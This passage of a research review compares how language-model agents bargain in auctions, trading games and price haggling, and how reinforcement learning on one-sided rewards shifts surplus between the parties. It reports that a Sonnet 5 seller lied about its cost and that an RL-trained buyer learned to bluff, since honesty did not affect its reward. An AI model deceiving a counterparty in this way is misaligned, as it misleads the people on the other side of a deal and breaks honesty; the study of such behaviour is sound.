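With full information, efficiency fell for nine of the ten models and rose only for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Erdogan and colleagues propose that each side holds out for the surplus it can now see, and their price data support this. With every model, sellers asked for more above their costs when they had exact numbers, and with nine models buyers bid further below their values. The agents' prices still ranked them in the right order, since the pairs formed by those prices could have produced over 99% of the possible surplus. Nearly all the loss came from pairs in which the buyer bid less than the seller asked.

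The damage was also greatest when agents had the most to gain by holding out. Full information reduced the number of completed trades for nine models when even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, but increased it for several models when that trade offered only a small gain.

But greed may not fully explain the lost trades. If a buyer values an item at 90 and the seller's cost is 30, both gain at any price in between, but even if they know both numbers, neither knows which price the other will name. The agents might recover many of the lost trades if they could revise their prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) suggests that this isn't guaranteed. In its markets, agents could see and improve on one another's standing offers. The large Gemini agents readily took profitable trades, while the large GPT agents often held out for more.

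In a smaller test with four models, giving exact numbers only to the sellers raised the sellers' share, and giving them only to the buyers lowered it. Each side therefore has a reason to want the numbers, even though total gains fell with most of the models when both sides had them.

### Weaker models lose less, or gain

Some of the strongest models had the biggest losses in auctions. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 30 percentage points, while the cheaper Sonnet 5 lost less than 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 19 points, while Gemini 3.7 Flash improved. This pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because the Gemini models also come from different generations and the study doesn't rank the ten models. All ten ran at low reasoning effort.

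The contrast is clearer in a second test, where two agents exchange resources that they value differently. Again, one version revealed only which resource the other side preferred, and another revealed exact values:

| Model | Efficiency with rankings only | Efficiency with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

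When given exact numbers, the two models that already found nearly all the value did worse, while models that had been missing a lot of it did better. Extra information can help an agent find a good trade or claim more of the gains, and those two models had little value left to find.

A trader who claims more can shrink the total gain from a deal. Suppose Ana has three apples, worth 5 each to her and 55 each to Bo, and Bo has three pears, worth 45 each to him and 95 each to Ana. If they swap everything, Ana gains 270 and Bo gains 30, a joint surplus of 300. If Bo gives only one pear for the three apples, he gains 120 and Ana gains 80, a joint surplus of 200. Bo's gain is four times as large, but the total is a third smaller. If Bo knows Ana's exact values, he can tell that she would still gain from this lopsided trade, which he couldn't tell from knowing only that she prefers pears.

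In markets where the second agent had more room to exploit the first, GPT-6 Sol made an average of 1.50 counteroffers of this kind per negotiation when it had exact values, compared with 0.63 when it did not. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum surplus, and the first agent's fell by 22.5 points.

With ten kinds of resources to trade instead of two, good exchanges became harder to find, and exact values raised efficiency for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's efficiency rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Only GPT-6 Sol's stayed about the same.

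### In two-party haggling, the split changes more than the total

The third test was a price-only game between one buyer and one seller, with at most six messages. Seven models scored higher and three (GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7) scored lower when given exact numbers rather than only an assurance that a profitable price existed. But this score, like AgenticPay's, rewards even splits, giving 1 for an even split and 0 for a failed negotiation.

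With exact numbers, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100% and the joint surplus rose too, but the average score of closed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The side that opened took most of the surplus. Grok sellers got 98.7% of it when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer did. Grok's haggling did not lose total value as the auction did, probably because a bargainer can see the other side's price and accept it, whereas bidders in the auction name their prices blindly.

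Some losses in the haggling game came from lies or mistakes. In one negotiation, a Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer took this as a sign of a high cost and raised its offer only to 26. The seller refused, although both would have gained. Sonnet 5 also tried to accept losing deals, which software blocked, in 8 of 90 negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side and in 5 of 90 when it knew only that a profitable price existed. In 11 of these 13 cases, the model had concluded in its written reasoning that it should reject the offer. Recent models can therefore still agree to losing deals, at least when they run at low reasoning effort.

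Most of these results come from a model playing copies of itself. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four models with one another, and full information reduced auction efficiency in all six pairings, by 5 to 15 percentage points. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had benefited when it played itself, lost value with every other partner. The researchers did not repeat identical runs, so small differences could be noise, but the drops of 19 points or more in the main auctions are probably too large to be noise.

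Exact values were much more useful to a neutral mediator than to the agents themselves. In another test of the trading game, a third copy of the model saw both sides' values and proposed a deal to maximize the joint surplus, and each side could accept or reject it. With full information, this mediator came close to the best possible total for all four models tested. When the agents negotiated the same trades directly, they did better with rankings alone than with exact values.

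## Models trained to bargain

Apart from Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers, the language models described so far were general assistants not trained to bargain. Several teams have trained models specifically for bargaining. One mid-sized model trained this way got far better prices than GPT-5.4, so a strong bargainer doesn't have to be one of the most capable models overall. But nearly all the teams rewarded the model only for its own side's gain, and much of the improvement came at the other side's expense.

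### How a price becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same negotiation several times, and a formula converts each result into a number called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make its choices in the higher-reward attempts more likely, without anyone having to identify which message or offer worked.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the AgenticPay team) trained a buyer in this way. The buyer and seller started as the same 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, but only the buyer learned. They haggled over 802 Amazon products for up to six rounds each, and the researchers kept another 128 for testing. Software blocked any sale below the seller's cost.

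For a deal at price P, the buyer's reward is:

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. When B is above C, R is the buyer's share of the surplus. A failed negotiation earns 0. An offer above the budget, or a message in the wrong format, ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

One test product was a bottle of cologne with a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24, which left $32.76 to divide:

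| Result | Buyer's reward | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at $56 | 0 | $32.76 |
| Deal at $46 | 10 / 32.76 = 0.31 | $22.76 |
| Deal at $30 | 26 / 32.76 = 0.79 | $6.76 |
| No deal | 0 | $0 |

The average of these four rewards is 0.27. If they came from four attempts at the same purchase during training, the choices that led to the $30 deal would become much more likely, those that led to the $46 deal slightly more likely, and the others less likely. The formula gives a failed negotiation the same reward as a deal at the full budget, although the failure destroys the entire surplus.

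When there is no bargaining zone, any sale price exceeds the buyer's budget by at least the gap between the two limits. The buyer then receives the minimum reward of −1, so it does better by walking away. Its average reward in these cases rose from −0.44 toward zero during training.

### Four phases of training

Training took 60 steps of 512 negotiations each. Liu and colleagues divide the buyer's behavior into four phases:

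1. In steps 0 to 12, the buyer stopped opening close to its budget and learned to open much lower, which got it better prices.
2. In steps 12 to 20, it opened so low that sellers walked away. The agreement rate fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising.
3. In steps 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers slightly, and agreements recovered.
4. In steps 30 to 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but the agreement rate stayed at around 90%.

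When negotiating for the cologne, the untrained buyer offered $50, then told the seller its maximum budget was $56 and paid that. The trained buyer offered $10, $25 and $30, said "I can go no higher", and got the bottle for $30. It was bluffing, since it could have paid $26 more. Honesty does not affect the reward, and the study did not measure whether training made the buyer lie more.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. The transcripts are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the buyer learned how low it could start and how slowly it could raise its offers. A test in which the agents exchanged only numbers would help distinguish the two explanations.

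### Who paid for the better prices

On the test products, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.7664. The best untrained model, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, scored 0.4021, and the buyer's own untrained version scored 0.0126, partly because about 10% of its negotiations ended in an offer over budget. The published agreement rates and shares also reveal roughly what the sellers received. The table gives average gains as a percentage of the available surplus, with failed negotiations counted as zero:

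| Buyer | Deals closed | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 73% | 18% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92% | 40% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 92% | 77% | 15% |

Training the buyer raised the joint surplus by about 19 percentage points, because more negotiations ended in a deal. But the buyer gained about 59 points and the seller lost about 41. The trained buyer closed the same fraction of deals as GPT-5.4, so its entire advantage over GPT-5.4 came out of the seller's profit.

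This test favored the trained buyer, which had practiced for thousands of negotiations against the same seller model. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried GPT-5.4 as the seller, and told the original seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. The table shows the average reward and the percentage of deals closed:

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 buyer |
|---|---|---|
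| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 (75%) | 0.18 (91%) |
| Begging | 0.70 (77%) | 0.38 (89%) |
| Insulting | 0.50 (73%) | 0.13 or 0.23 (64%) |
| Unyielding | 0.12 (40%) | 0.00 or 0.03 (7%) |

The main text and the appendix give different rewards for GPT-5.4 in the last two rows. The trained buyer's rewards in this table may also be too high. They nearly equal its reported share in the deals that closed, which cannot be right if failures score zero and at least 23% of the negotiations failed. Multiplying that share by the agreement rate gives about 0.31 against the GPT-5.4 seller, instead of 0.41. With this correction, the trained buyer would still be ahead in every row.

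The trained buyer's effect on joint surplus depended on the seller. With a GPT-5.4 seller, it failed to close a quarter of the worthwhile deals, compared with 9% for a GPT-5.4 buyer, so its tougher bargaining reduced the joint surplus. With the unyielding seller, it closed far more deals than GPT-5.4 did and increased the surplus. Liu and colleagues also argue that general models give in to begging out of "artificial empathy", but their data barely support this for GPT-5.4, whose reward fell from 0.40 with the ordinary seller to 0.38 with the begging one.

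Rewarding an agent only for its own surplus can also increase the joint surplus when the agent has to choose its trading partner. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, an overlapping team trained a seller this way in negotiations with several buyers, and the seller learned to probe for buyers with larger budgets. In the transcript described earlier, the seller's agent ignored a buyer whose limit was $14.71 higher than the limit of the buyer it pursued. If those limits reflect what the item was worth to each buyer, switching buyers would have added $14.71 to the joint surplus, whatever the price.

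### The five-model tournament

Untrained models also differ a lot in bargaining style. In the Yale tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, the winner was OpenAI's o3. Every pairing bargained over the same 600 products, 400 of which had a bargaining zone. These are the results for those 400:

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
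| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller. If its cost were $100, it would ask for $304, then about $192, then about $141. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the accommodating buyer mentioned earlier, conceded fastest.

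Bergemann and colleagues gave all five models the same expert advice, which included opening aggressively and making smaller and smaller concessions. Some of o3's lead may therefore come from following instructions well.

The other side generally did worse against o3, even though o3 closed more deals. Sellers received an average of 65% of the available surplus when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer and 52% when o3 was, counting failed negotiations as zero. Replacing Flash with o3 raised the joint surplus by about 12 percentage points, but the buyer's share rose by 25 points while the sellers' fell by 14.

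When there was no bargaining zone, sellers facing o3 as the buyer agreed to a price below their cost in 5% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.4% for any other buyer. Against o3, GPT-4.1 sellers did so 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers 9.5%, but o3 sellers never did. A strong bargainer can thus reduce the joint surplus by persuading a weaker one to sell at a loss.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning pull apart

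Bergemann and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, the models imitated transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. In the second, they learned by reinforcement against GPT-4.1. The table shows the clearest case, the 14B seller, and the main exception, the 8B buyer, both tested against GPT-4.1:

| Stage | 14B seller: deals | 14B seller: share | 8B buyer: deals | 8B buyer: share |
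|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97% | 39% | 54% | 22% |
| After imitation | 49% | 51–68% | 70% | 41% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 40% | 70% | 20% |

Imitation training got the 14B seller a larger share of each deal, but the seller failed to close half of the worthwhile deals. Its average gain therefore fell from 38% of the available surplus to at most 34%, and the joint surplus fell by half. Reinforcement learning made it close deals readily again, which raised its average gain to 40%. Imitation improved both the 8B buyer's share and its agreement rate, because the buyer had been so weak before training.

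Bergemann and colleagues attribute the eagerness to the reward, which gave the model its share of the surplus for a deal and zero for anything else, apart from points for correct formatting and consistent offers. Suppose a seller has a cost of $60 and the buyer's limit is $40. The seller's reward is zero whether it walks away or sells at $40 and loses $20. Liu and colleagues' reward would give −1 for the equivalent mistake by a buyer. In negotiations with no bargaining zone, the 8B seller's rate of losing deals fell from 4% to 0.5% after imitation, then returned to 4% after reinforcement learning without such a penalty. The rate reached 6.5% against o3-mini, which the seller had not faced in training. The 14B seller almost never made this mistake at any stage.

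The missing penalty cannot be the only thing that went wrong in training. After reinforcement learning, the 8B buyer closed no more deals than before, and its share, which the reward was meant to increase, fell by half.

### Do larger models learn more?

The four Gemma 4 sellers trained by Tabacof and Joglekar bargained over contracts with seven to ten issues. The researchers first used the same learning rate for every size, which sets how far each training step changes the model, and then repeated the training at three times that rate. The scores use the scale described earlier, from −0.3 to 1:

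| Size (effective parameters) | Score before training | Gain at the original rate | Gain at triple the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12B | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31B | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

The gains rose steadily with model size only at the original rate. At triple that rate, the 4.5B model gained the most, so the steady rise partly reflects a rate that suited small models badly. The larger models also used more computing power for the same number of steps, and each version was trained only once. The finding that larger models scored higher both before and after training is better supported. The best of the trained 2.3B sellers scored 0.473, which was still below the untrained 12B model.

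After training at the original rate, the smallest model reached agreement in 91% of its negotiations, down from 94%, but its score per deal rose, and the two effects canceled out. At ten times the rate, it learned mostly to refuse. It reached agreement in only 88% of its negotiations, and in the rest it repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns. This was the seller that had improved mostly against the GPT buyer, and over half of its messages began with "I appreciate".

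The two largest models learned to propose most of a contract in their first message. When trained at triple the learning rate, the 31B seller did this in nearly every negotiation, up from 26% before training. The tactic may work for the same reason that the first proposal usually won in Magentic Marketplace. But it cannot explain all of the gains from training, because the 4.5B model gained the most and rarely opened this way.

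Tabacof and Joglekar also added up both sides' scores on closed deals to measure the effect on buyers. The 31B seller gained about the same at both learning rates. At the original rate, the buyer lost 0.072 and the total barely changed. At triple that rate, the buyer lost 0.039 and the total rose by 0.042. The 12B model showed the same pattern. Rewarding a model for one side's gain can therefore teach it to create value or only to take it, depending on the learning rate. Each version was trained only once, though, so this difference needs to be replicated.

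### What training does to the link with capability

A small model trained to bargain can match general models many times its size. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on each of six games, including price haggling, a job offer and scheduling a meeting. Its average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619, about the same as GPT-4.1 (0.625), GPT-5.1 (0.619) and GPT-5.2 (0.613). GPT-5.5 scored 0.708 without this training.

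The three older GPT models show no improvement from one release to the next, but GPT-5.5 is clearly better. Such scores can depend heavily on the opponent. As a buyer in a game from Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench, GPT-4.1 originally got almost none of the surplus. In Hua and colleagues' version of the game, it got 80%, probably because it faced a different seller.

Training on one game helped mainly in games with a similar structure, and training on some games did not help in any other. Tabacof and Joglekar found a similar limit when they tested their sellers on used cars, which they had left out of training, and only two of the eight gains were statistically clear. Specialized training can therefore make up for lower general capability in the negotiations it covers, but greater general capability still gives a better starting point and probably carries over to more kinds of deals.

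Model size and general reputation are therefore poor guides to how well another party's agent will bargain. Liu and colleagues' buyer would look unremarkable on a general leaderboard, yet it left sellers less than a third of what GPT-5.4 left them.

### Rewards for joint gain

None of the three main training studies rewards the agent for the other side's gain. Hua and colleagues come slightly closer by tying the reward in their multi-issue games to a calculated reference deal that is efficient and fair. The reward rises most steeply around the agent's result in that deal, but it keeps rising beyond it. If the reference result is 0.6 out of 1, the agent gets a reward of 0.54 for reaching it and 0.82 for taking 0.8. The agent therefore still gets the highest reward by taking everything.

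In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had models divide items with copies of themselves, then trained the models to imitate the better games. The players' goals ranged from a shared one, which rewarded joint gain, to strict rivalry. In both cooperative and competitive games, scores rose to 14 to 17 times their original level in self-play and 2.5 to 6 times with human partners. These multiples are large partly because the models played so badly before training.

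*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) also rewards a shared result. Two agents with conflicting values discuss a question, and another model scores their joint answer from 0 to 5, with 0 for no agreement. The score measures the quality of the compromise rather than an economic surplus.

An agent rewarded only for joint surplus would bargain poorly in a price-only game, because as the buyer of the cologne it would have no reason to resist paying $56.

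In a multi-issue game, a mixed reward could work better. This reward would equal the agent's own gain plus a weight w times the other side's gain. In the example at the start of this report, issue B was worth 4 to the buyer and 10 to the seller. Giving up B subtracts 4 from the buyer's reward and adds 10w, so the buyer does better by conceding B whenever w is above 0.4. It would still keep issue A, worth 10 to the buyer and 4 to the seller, at any weight up to 1. This produces the efficient trade, with 10 points for each side.

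A rigid opponent might exploit such an agent, but none of these studies has trained a recent model on a mixed reward and then tested it against a hard bargainer such as Liu and colleagues' buyer.
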